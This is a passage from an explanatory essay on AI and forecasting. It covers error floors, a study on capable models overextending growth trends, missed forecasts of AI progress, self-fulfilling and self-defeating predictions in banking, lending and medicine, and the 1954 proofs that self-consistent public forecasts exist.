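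For rare events, the lowest achievable expected error is small, but it is hard to know whether a forecast is any good. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the best expected Brier score is about 0.001. A forecast of 1 in 100 has an expected score only 0.00008 worse, although an insurer who believed it might charge ten times too much. Even if the event never occurred, it would take about 300 independent cases to rule out a 1 in 100 chance at the usual 5% level. AI can search history for similar events, but there may be few for some risks, such as a new kind of pandemic.

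Discoveries are hard to predict because anyone who could predict a new proof in full would already have it. A forecaster can still estimate when someone will find it, or in which field the next breakthrough will come. Chandak and colleagues point out that breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks are often possibilities nobody listed beforehand. A yes-or-no question makes such events look easier to predict than they are, because its writer has already thought of the possibility. The team therefore trained its model on open questions, such as which company the US government would buy more than 5% of by September 2025.

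Opponents may become harder to predict as forecasting improves. In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Ben chooses heads 70% of the time. If Anna's AI forecaster detects this pattern, she can choose heads every time and win 70% of the games. But if Ben gets an equally good forecaster, he can predict that Anna will choose heads and switch to tails. Anna can then predict the switch. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random, with equal chances, so that neither can gain by predicting the other.

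Anna's best forecast of Ben's choice is now 50%. Because both players have good forecasters, the floor has risen from 0.21 to 0.25, its maximum. Military planners choosing where to attack and tax inspectors choosing whom to audit have similar reasons to be unpredictable.

Competition on a prediction market, by contrast, makes prices more accurate, so the same forecasting skill earns less money even though the events are no less predictable. One company founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had used up most of the easy opportunities and rivals with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

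### When more capable models do worse

The argument for rising accuracy also assumes that more capable models make better forecasts. They generally do on yes-or-no questions. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts for some series of numbers that grow faster and faster but can suddenly reverse, as in epidemics and price bubbles.

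The researchers tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave a range of possible values, including a middle estimate and a high value that the outcome had a 10% chance of exceeding. They then compared each model's accuracy with its score on an index of general capability. In the table, a correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always did better, and −1 that they always did worse.

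| Series | How far ahead | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that a public-health measure reverses | Up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth with similar sudden drops | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US house prices after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
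| Prices during hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The comparison with steady growth shows that sudden drops alone do not cause the problem. More capable models are better at detecting accelerating growth and extend it further, so their high estimates rise while their low estimates hardly change. If the growth stops, their forecasts are far too high. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

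Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for Covid-19, so that more capable models did better, but it made no difference for hyperinflation.

The score on a yes-or-no question may not reflect this kind of error at all. Suppose an epidemic ends with 900 cases, and two models had each given a 10% chance of more than 1,000. One put that 10% on 2,000 cases, and the other put it on a million. Both get a Brier score of 0.01 on whether cases would exceed 1,000. Merrill and colleagues use a score that adds up the Brier penalties at every possible threshold. The penalties at thresholds above 1,000 total 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, for the first model and almost 10,000 for the second.

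In a simulated strategy game, the researchers asked yes-or-no and numerical questions about the same worlds. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of +0.45) but worse on the long-range numerical ones (−0.42). We therefore can't judge from yes-or-no benchmarks whether AI forecasts of epidemics or inflation are becoming safer to use. The Forecasting Research Institute, where all three researchers work, planned to add questions about numerical ranges to ForecastBench in fall 2026.

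A full AI forecaster with search tools might do better than the models in the main tests on real data, which saw only numbers and had their reasoning set to a minimum. The researchers also chose the housing, hyperinflation and Covid-19 data because the trend had reversed, so those cases can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The measles data are better evidence of that, since they cover every usable season before the vaccine. But a forecaster who gave enough weight to the fact that epidemics end would avoid much of this error, so it is not part of the floor.

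### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have also mostly underestimated progress in AI itself. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares what happened with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of mathematics and programming.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
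| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

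Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. The biggest surprise was in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance earlier in the summer of solving one in 2026. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

One such miss is weak evidence, because an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. The misses are also less independent than they look, since anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will be wrong on many questions. Alexander reports that some experts therefore don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem.

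But Todd identifies two errors that seem avoidable. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also assumed that test scores rise by a fixed number of points, when a rise from 2% to 4% tends to be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Correcting both errors made Todd's forecasts more accurate.

Although some forecasts were too low, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander found that at first glance the scientists had got the pace about right.

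Some forecasts of AI's abilities have been much too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines how long a task AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times what OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times what Google had measured. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast AI would master tests, and some have overestimated how well that skill would carry over to messier work.

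AI forecasting has also improved faster than many expected. In a podcast discussed by Bastani and colleagues in October 2025, the election forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years, and AI matched them on ForecastBench within one. According to Alexander, Metaculus forecasters in July 2026 gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. Given this record, anyone who expects AI forecasters to stall at the human level needs evidence that forecasting error is close to its floor, which nobody has yet measured.

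## Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and merely accurate forecasts

Better evidence and reasoning can make a forecast accurate, but so can the actions of people who believe it. In 1948, Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. One of his examples is a student so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying.

Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could then find jobs only with employers who needed to replace strikers, so the unionists seemed to have been right. As evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them.

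The philosopher Karl Popper used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for the influence of a prediction on the event predicted (autobiography, quoted in the blog Philosophy by the Way, 2019). In the Greek legend, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He leaves Corinth to avoid the couple he takes for his parents, kills a stranger who is really his father, and marries the stranger's widow, who is his mother. If he had ignored the oracle, he would probably have stayed in Corinth. Popper's term also covers self-defeating forecasts, because a prediction can influence an event by preventing it.

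### What would have happened otherwise

Later writers dropped Merton's requirement that the belief be false at first, because sometimes the belief is neither true nor false when it is formed. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. The crowd may have been neither violent nor peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore calls the initial belief "false or arbitrary", and asks whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had held back.

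Forecasts give another reason to drop the requirement. The claim "this bank is insolvent" may be false on Monday, but nobody can check the forecast "this bank will fail by Friday" until Friday. It is even harder to show that a single 90% forecast is false.

A better test is whether the event would have happened if nobody had made the forecast. For a plain prediction that something will happen, there are four possibilities:

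| | Would have happened without the forecast | Would not have happened without the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Happens** | Merely accurate | Self-fulfilling |
| **Does not happen** | Self-defeating | Merely wrong |

A forecaster's record shows only which row a forecast belongs in, not which column.

For probability forecasts, the test compares the chance of the event with and without the forecast. In the earlier example of shaky banks, 20% fail without a warning and 90% fail after one. If the warning never saves a bank, then of every 90 that fail after a warning, 20 would have failed anyway and 70 failed because of it. We may know these proportions without knowing which group a particular bank belongs to.

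The philosophers King and Mertens use a looser test in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Suppose a teacher hears a prediction that a pupil will do well and sets her harder work, which makes her succeed. Without the prediction, the pupil would have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway. King and Mertens still call the prediction self-fulfilling, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. Their approach suits questions of blame, but the stricter test, which classes this prediction as merely accurate, is more useful for judging how much difference a forecast made.

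### Targets, threats and imposed results

A story told by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz shows that the test is not enough by itself. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she describes an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who predicted that a lady would die within a week. The lady died, and the king suspected that the astrologer might have murdered her to prove his accuracy. If he did, she would have lived had he not made the prediction, but her death did not depend on anyone believing it, because he could have killed her without telling anyone what he had predicted.

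A self-fulfilling forecast needs someone to rely on it as information. Under King and Mertens's definition, someone must find the prediction credible enough to use, and their use of it must bring about the outcome. Véliz remarks that it is easy to predict where people will be tomorrow if you put them in jail. That prediction is merely accurate, because the prisoners will be there whether or not anyone predicts it.

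A target is a statement of what someone intends to achieve. A government's promise of 300,000 new homes may help to get them built, even if nobody believes they would have been built anyway. King and Mertens argue that a "prediction" stops being one once everyone involved treats it only as a means of bringing about the result. Biggs similarly counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is causing the outcome. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is only a convention, so their behavior doesn't meet Biggs's condition.

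A threat is a statement of what the speaker will do unless someone else gives in. A kidnapper who says a hostage will die unless the family pays is not estimating a probability. If the family pays and the hostage lives, the threat has worked, whereas a forecast of the hostage's death would have been wrong.

It can be hard to tell whether people acted on a belief or used it as an excuse. Merton argued that white Americans gave Black children worse schooling because they believed those children were less intelligent, and pointed to the results as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief mostly served to justify hatred and fear. If white voters would have refused to pay for equal schools whatever they believed about intelligence, the belief was not self-fulfilling.

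### Bank runs

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a simple model of when a run causes a bank to fail and when the bank would have failed anyway. Suppose a bank has $90 million in deposits, $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans. If depositors demand more than $20 million at once, the bank runs out of cash while still owing them $70 million, and a receiver takes over. The receiver gets 10% less for the loans than the bank would have collected by keeping them.

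| Share of the loans that borrowers will repay | Value if the bank keeps them | Value after a run | A trusted forecast that the bank will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $68.0 million | $61.2 million | Merely accurate, because the bank cannot pay $70 million either way |
| 95% | $76.0 million | $68.4 million | Self-fulfilling if enough depositors act on it |
| 100% | $80.0 million | $72.0 million | Likely to be wrong, because even depositors who wait will get their money |

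A run can bring down an otherwise sound bank only if borrowers will repay between 87.5% and about 97% of the loans. Within that range, depositors have good reason to join a run. Biggs points out that they lose little by withdrawing unnecessarily but may lose a great deal by wrongly staying.

Merton's bank would have survived for years without the rumour, but most real banks that failed seem to have been in serious trouble already. Correia and colleagues report that US banks that failed before deposit insurance repaid on average only 75% of what they owed, and that recoveries were also low at banks that had suffered runs. In their model, a sound bank's loans are worth at least as much as it still owes, so its creditors lose no more than the share of value that receivership destroys. A typical failed bank could therefore have been sound only if receivership destroyed at least a quarter of its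 loans' value.

*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same three economists, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on US banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs too, but usually survived. Some borrowed from other banks or temporarily stopped withdrawals. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, some owners put in their own cash to show confidence.

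This evidence suggests that most accurate forecasts of bank failure in this period would have been merely accurate, though it does not rule out self-fulfilling failures. Later scholars found that the Bank of the United States, which closed in 1930, had made risky property loans and concealed its weaknesses by fraud, although Milton Friedman thought a run had destroyed a "perfectly good bank".

Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling also depends on exactly what it predicts, including the deadline. Biggs cites a study of the panic of 1893 that could not distinguish banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from banks that never suspended them. A forecast that a bank would suspend withdrawals could therefore be self-fulfilling even where a forecast that it would fail would be wrong. To see why the deadline matters, suppose a forecast sets off a run in May that closes a bank that would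 otherwise have failed in December. The forecast was self-fulfilling if it said the bank would fail by June, but merely accurate if it said the bank would fail by the end of the year.

### Loans and medical prognoses

A lender's prediction of default can cause the default, even without any panic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost causes the default. On a five-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment is about $203 at 8% interest and about $294 at 25%. A borrower who can afford $250 a month will repay the loan at 8% but default at 25%.

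The high-risk rating is self-fulfilling for that borrower. It is merely accurate for someone who loses their job and could not have paid even $203, and wrong for someone who can manage $294. The lender sees only who defaulted, so it can't tell the first two cases apart. It could learn more by offering the ordinary rate to a random sample of high-risk applicants. If it refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

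King and Mertens describe a more serious case, in which a comatose patient's tests point to a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. Suppose a model gives each of 100 such patients a 95% chance of a poor outcome, but 30 of them would recover with continued treatment. If the doctors continue treating all 100, the model's Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time. If they withdraw treatment from everyone, all 100 patients die and the model gets an almost perfect score of 0.0025.

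The doctors in this example used the prognosis as information and may have believed they were acting in the patients' interests. They did not impose the result the way the astrologer may have. But 30 people died who would otherwise have recovered, and those deaths made the model look much more accurate.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a health agency forecasts an 80% chance that an epidemic will overwhelm hospitals within two months. People get vaccinated and avoid crowds, the government opens extra wards, and the hospitals cope. If the hospitals would have been overwhelmed without the warning, the forecast was self-defeating. It may also have been very useful, although critics can cite the fact that the hospitals coped as evidence of a false alarm.

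Hospitals face a smaller version of this problem when they use models to predict which patients will soon have to return. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a high-risk forecast can prompt extra care that keeps the patient from coming back. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of readmission, the model correctly says so, and follow-up care reduces the number who return from 60 to 20. The extra care raises the model's Brier score from an expected 0.24 to 0.32. Unlike the model in the coma example, whose score improved because patients died, this one has helped to prevent 40 readmissions and now scores worse than a forecaster who always says 50%.

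The hospital could then make things worse by retraining the model on the new results. If it doesn't record who received extra care, the model may rate those patients as low-risk. The hospital would then stop giving them the extra care, and readmissions would rise again.

### Moore's law and fear of job losses

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder it is named after, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe how it became a shared schedule for the chip industry. Each company expected its rivals to keep up with it and invested to avoid falling behind. The US industry's technology roadmaps used the law as a baseline, which helped companies, investors and governments plan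 together.

Moore's law only loosely fits the definition of a self-fulfilling forecast. Moore began by describing an existing trend, so his first forecasts could have been merely accurate. Later the industry knew that its own investment kept the trend going, which makes the law more like a target or a convention. Chips would surely have improved without it, though perhaps more slowly or less steadily. Expectations also couldn't have produced any rate of progress at all, because engineers still had to find ways to make smaller transistors.

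In June 2026 the economist Robert Shiller warned that fear of losing jobs to AI could itself destroy jobs. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* that Shiller pointed to the Great Depression. Only about 2% of US households owned shares in 1929, so the stock market crash could not have done all the damage directly. Shiller blamed a collapse in spending by people suddenly unsure of their future income. If workers now save more because they expect AI to replace them, businesses will sell less and hire fewer people, which will make the fear look justified.

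This could fulfil a forecast that there will be fewer jobs, but not a forecast that AI will do the work instead. Observers might still confuse the two. Shiller recalls that journalists blamed factory machines for the 1957–58 downturn and called it the "Automation Recession", though later accounts described it as an ordinary cyclical dip.

So far there is better evidence of the fear than of its effects on employment. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. But Roytburg also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI. That finding is a weak test of Shiller's mechanism, because a general fall in spending could reduce employment without changing the mix. Shiller presumably hopes his warning will be self-defeating, since it ends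 by appealing to technology leaders to stop spreading the fear.

### Véliz on prediction and power

Véliz makes a much broader claim in the 2026 book *Prophecy*. According to its publisher, Swift Press, the book argues that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling and that their main promise is power over others. In *The best books on Prophecy* (2026), Véliz told Nigel Warburton that because there are no facts about the future yet, a prediction is closer to a "veiled command" than to the description of the world it appears to be. On this view, someone who predicts that there will be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students not to study computer science. Véliz also said that people who ask about the future are often anxious and want to know what to do, which gives the predictor power over them. Véliz concludes that when predictions about people become more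 accurate, it is because someone is determining what those people will do.

The lending and medical cases support part of this argument. The borrower cannot choose the interest rate, and the patient in a coma cannot object to the prognosis. Biggs also lists power among the main reasons false beliefs survive long enough to fulfil themselves, because weaker people cannot challenge them.

But self-defeating forecasts show that the general claim is too strong. Véliz herself gives the example of the 1971 boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier. Ali predicted an easy win to intimidate Frazier, but according to Véliz the prediction made Frazier fight harder, and he won. Véliz advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance", which would be poor advice if predictions about people could rarely be defeated. According to the description of *Prophecy and Prediction*, a podcast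 interview with Véliz, forecasts often become self-fulfilling or self-defeating. That claim is easier to defend.

Whether a forecast becomes self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on what the people acting on it are trying to achieve and whether they think the predicted event can be prevented, not on how much power they have. A hospital, for example, has great power over its patients whether it uses a forecast to withdraw treatment or to provide extra care.

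A forecast can fulfil itself even when people want to avoid the outcome. Depositors don't want their bank to fail, but those who protect themselves by withdrawing money make failure more likely. Getting vaccinated against a predicted epidemic, by contrast, makes the epidemic less likely. Forecasts of danger tend to fulfil themselves when individual precautions add to the danger and to defeat themselves when precautions reduce it.

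An accurate prediction about a person also doesn't always show that someone has controlled them. Biggs reports that teachers' expectations are usually accurate, in that they match pupils' earlier results. A teacher who expects a strong pupil to do well may simply know the pupil. King and Mertens regard self-fulfilling prophecies as the exception, because they think most reactions to a prediction make it less likely to come true. They don't count cases, so their claim is no more settled than Véliz's. Self-fulfilling forecasts may still be over-represented among the forecasts people keep trusting, because self-defeating forecasts look like mistakes.

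### What is wrong with a self-fulfilling prophecy in itself

Critics usually object to self-fulfilling prophecies because they cause harm, such as a default or a death. King and Mertens ask what would be wrong with one even if the result were good. They start with what they call a process mistake, which is treating something as outside your influence when your own actions affect it. A lender makes this mistake by treating a borrower's risk of default as fixed when the interest rate the lender charges affects it.

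The mistake makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The forecaster can say she was only predicting, and the manager who used the forecast can say he was only preparing for what was going to happen. Neither intended to cause the outcome. King and Mertens think the problem gets worse when organisations separate the people who build predictive models from those who use them, as an article in the Harvard Business Review recommended. Then there may be nobody who can see the whole process.

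Self-fulfilling prophecies also hide errors. King and Mertens imagine that a software bug makes a city's predictions of crime hotspots random. One police captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots. They record more crime there because more of them are looking, so the captain concludes that the predictions are good. A captain in another precinct changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many. Recorded crime there is no higher than elsewhere, so this captain starts to suspect the software.

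(Biggs might not count the first captain's case, because he requires the prediction to change reality and not just how people perceive it. The answer depends on the forecast. The extra patrols may not have changed how much crime took place, but they did change how much crime the police recorded. A forecast of recorded crime would therefore be self-fulfilling even on Biggs's definition.)

Lucky guesses can also hide a bad method, but they are unlikely to keep hiding it over many forecasts. Self-fulfilling forecasts can keep coming true, and each success makes people more willing to act on the next one. If the city also uses the new crime records to update the software, the software may predict still more crime in the same places, and the city may send still more officers there. Checking old predictions against outcomes is normally a sensible precaution, but here it would make the captain more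 confident in the faulty software.

This part of the argument applies even when everyone understands what is happening. The doctors in the coma case may know that withdrawing life support will lead to death, but they still can't learn from the death whether the prognosis was right. It would therefore be a mistake for them to trust the test more because its predictions keep coming true.

King and Mertens contrast self-fulfilling prophecies with self-defeating ones, which at least alert people that something has gone wrong. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because people can misunderstand what went wrong. If a warning helps curb an epidemic, the public may decide that the forecasters exaggerated and ignore the next warning.

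The best check is a controlled study in which nobody acts on some of the predictions. The police could leave patrols unchanged in a random half of the predicted hotspots and compare crime figures there with those in similar areas. King and Mertens accept that people often need to use predictions before such a study is possible. Doctors treating coma patients would also have to decide whether they could justify continuing life support to test a prognosis.

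## When a published forecast can still be correct

A forecaster can try to allow for how people will react to a forecast, but the adjusted forecast will cause a different reaction, which calls for another adjustment, and so on. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that under fairly general conditions there is a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it.

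### The reaction function

The reaction function *f*(*p*) gives the probability of an event after a forecaster publishes the probability *p*. A forecast is self-consistent if the event's probability after publication equals the published number, that is, if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose a town may run out of petrol this week, and the chance of a shortage is *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p* when a trusted forecaster publishes a probability *p*. The chance is 20% if she says there is no chance of a shortage, but 70% if she says a shortage is certain, because drivers rush to fill their tanks. A forecast of 80% is too high, because it leads to a 60% chance. Solving *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p* gives the only self-consistent forecast, 40%.

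The forecaster could also find this number by repeated correction. If she publishes 80%, the chance becomes 60%. If she then publishes 60%, it becomes 50%, and further corrections give 45%, 42.5% and so on. Each forecast is half as far from 40% as the one before.

The gap halves because the slope of the reaction function is 0.5. If *p*\* is the self-consistent forecast and the slope is *b*, then *f*(*p*) − *p*\* = *b*(*p* − *p*\*), so each correction multiplies the gap by *b*. The gap shrinks whenever *b* is between −1 and 1. If *b* is between −1 and 0, the forecasts alternate above and below *p*\* as they approach it. If *b* is −1, as in *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecaster who starts at 80% will switch between 80% and 20% forever.

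Correcting the forecast in public works only if drivers ignore the earlier numbers. Petrol they bought on Monday because of an 80% forecast is no longer available on Tuesday. A forecaster who knows how drivers would respond to each forecast can avoid this problem by working out the corrections privately and publishing only the final forecast of 40%.

A self-consistent forecast can still do harm. If the chance of a shortage would have been 20% without any forecast, publishing 40% doubles it.

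### The 1954 proofs

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public forecast could come true despite its effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it can if the reaction function, which relates the outcome to the published forecast, is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps.

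A graph shows why, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The curve plotting the resulting probability for each forecast must start on or above the diagonal when the forecast is 0, because a probability can't be negative, and end on or below it when the forecast is 1, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

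The 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several forecasts at once. For example, a forecaster might publish forecasts of the prices of ten goods, where each price affects the other nine. If the actual prices change continuously with the forecasts and stay within the range of possible forecasts, at least one set of ten forecasts will be correct when published.

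*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a market in which suppliers' expectations depend on a public price forecast. For instance, suppose the price of wheat will be $15 minus half the price farmers expect. If they all believe a forecast of $12, they will plant a lot of wheat and the price will be only $9. But if they all believe a forecast of $10, the price will be $10, as forecast.

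Simon's example was an election in which some voters respond to the polls. A bandwagon effect draws voters to the candidate who is ahead, and an underdog effect draws them to the one behind. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each percentage point the published figure is above 50% moves 0.2% of the electorate.

| | Result if the pollster publishes 55% | Self-consistent forecast |
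|---|---|---|
| Voters join the leader | 56% | 56.25% |
| Voters ignore the poll | 55% | 55% |
| Voters join the underdog | 54% | About 54.2% |

In each case the pollster can publish a correct figure by allowing for the effect. These forecasts give a vote share rather than a probability, but the graph works the same way.

Suppose the underdog effect is ten times stronger. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 45%. Correcting the forecast to 45% would lead to a result of 65%, and correcting it again to 65% would lead to 25%. Each correction doubles the error because the slope is −2, meaning that each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the result by two. A published forecast of about 51.7% would still match the result.

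The philosopher Roger Buck thought a correct public forecast was possible if repeatedly correcting a failed forecast led to convergence. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem, which shows that a correct forecast exists whether or not a forecaster could reach it this way.

### When no forecast is correct

The proof fails if the reaction function jumps. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often decide which students need extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability is below a fixed threshold. A small change in the forecast can then greatly change the outcome.

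Suppose a student has a 90% chance of dropping out without help and a 10% chance with it, and the school helps everyone whose forecast risk is above 50%. Then *f*(*p*) is 0.9 when *p* is at most 0.5 and 0.1 when *p* is higher. If the forecaster says 90%, the student gets help and the risk falls to 10%. If she says 10%, the student gets no help and the risk is 90%. On the graph, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast is correct. The closest forecast, 50%, is 40 percentage points too low.

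The student is much better off with the incorrect forecast of 90%, which brings help, than with 50%.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around the problem, in a limited sense, by choosing at random between two nearby forecasts. In the school example, she could publish 50% for half of such students and 50.1% for the rest. The first group would get no help and 90% would drop out, while the second group would get help and only 10% would drop out. Overall, half the students would drop out, almost exactly her average forecast. But checking each group separately would show that both forecasts were badly wrong.

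Forecasts like these may also contain almost no information. In Perdomo's example, the event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so again no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is about 0.25 (lower is better). If she always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, so her forecasts would always be slightly wrong, but they would be far more accurate, with a score of 0.01.

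### When two forecasts are correct

A jump in the other direction can make more than one forecast correct. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if a forecast puts their bank's chance of failure at 30% or higher, and ignore any lower forecast. The bank's chance of failure is 95% if they withdraw and 5% if they don't. Either 5% or 95% would then be a correct forecast. By publishing one of them, the forecaster determines the bank's true risk rather than discovering it.

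As with the shaky banks in the earlier example, her results won't show this. She will be calibrated whether she publishes 5% or 95% for every such bank, with an expected Brier score of 0.0475 either way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such situations to an echo chamber, because the data a forecast produces give no reason to doubt it.

The problem also arises without a jump. Suppose the chance of failure rises steadily from 5% to 95% as the forecast goes from 25% to 35%. The curve now crosses the diagonal at 27.5% as well, so there are three self-consistent forecasts. The middle one is hard to use because the curve is steep there. If the forecaster publishes 28%, the chance of failure becomes 32%, and if she keeps correcting her forecast to match, it rises to 68% and then 95%. If she starts at 27%, it falls to 23% and then 5%.

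Palacio-Vera relates these cases to how people respond to one another. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the route they expect others to take. In a group of only trackers, there may be a range of correct forecasts. If everyone believes a forecast that 70% of people will join in, 70% will, and a forecast of 40% would also have come true if everyone had believed it.

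A published forecast can be wrong if people only partly believe it. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the true share will be half of whatever she says. The true share is then seven sixteenths, as she privately predicted, so her public forecast is wrong. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public forecast is possible here, but if the outcome were always half the published number, a forecast of zero would be correct.

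### Are real reactions continuous?

The mathematician Karl Aubert objected to Simon treating votes as a continuous variable, because people vote for one candidate or another, and an electorate of 1,000 cannot give anyone 562.5 votes. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and thought Simon's proof was unnecessary because pollsters had already published forecasts that came true. More broadly, Aubert (1984) suggested in *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* that social scientists were borrowing advanced mathematics because of the prestige it had gained in physics.

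The astronomer John Barrow made a similar objection in the book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in Times Higher Education's *Taking it to the limits* (1998) that Simon had only meant to show that it is logically possible for a published poll to be accurate. Barrow answered in a letter that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things like choices.

Barrow is right about the theorem, but it is only a minor obstacle that votes come in whole numbers. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine votes. The result minus the forecast can't be negative when the forecast is 0 or positive when the forecast is 1,000, and it changes by at most ten votes each time the forecast rises by one. At least one forecast must therefore be within five votes of the result it produces, which would make it an excellent forecast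 even if it isn't exactly right.

Probability forecasts avoid even this small error if the forecaster is unsure how each person will react. Each driver either fills up or doesn't, but the probability of a shortage can still change smoothly with the forecast. Large groups also tend to respond more smoothly because people have different thresholds. If some drivers fill up at a forecast of 20%, others at 25% and others at 30%, a small change in the forecast won't make them all fill up at once.

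A jump is more likely when one person or institution follows a fixed rule, as in the school example, or when everyone uses the same threshold. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites a 1995 critique by Henshel as an example of the view that the assumption of continuous reactions doesn't fit social life, so the 1954 result rarely applies. The mathematics can't settle how common jumps are. Durlauf's defence is sound against Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible, because a single counterexample refutes that claim. But the defence doesn't show that a correct forecast exists in any particular election or market.

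Economists nevertheless built a lot on the idea. In 1961 John Muth drew on the 1954 proofs to develop the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's beliefs about the economy are consistent with what happens when they act on them. Modigliani and Simon themselves viewed the theory negatively, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*.

### Jordan's result

There may also be no correct forecast in an ordinary market, where no official follows a threshold rule. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of people trading under uncertainty. In this model, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct forecast unless the public forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

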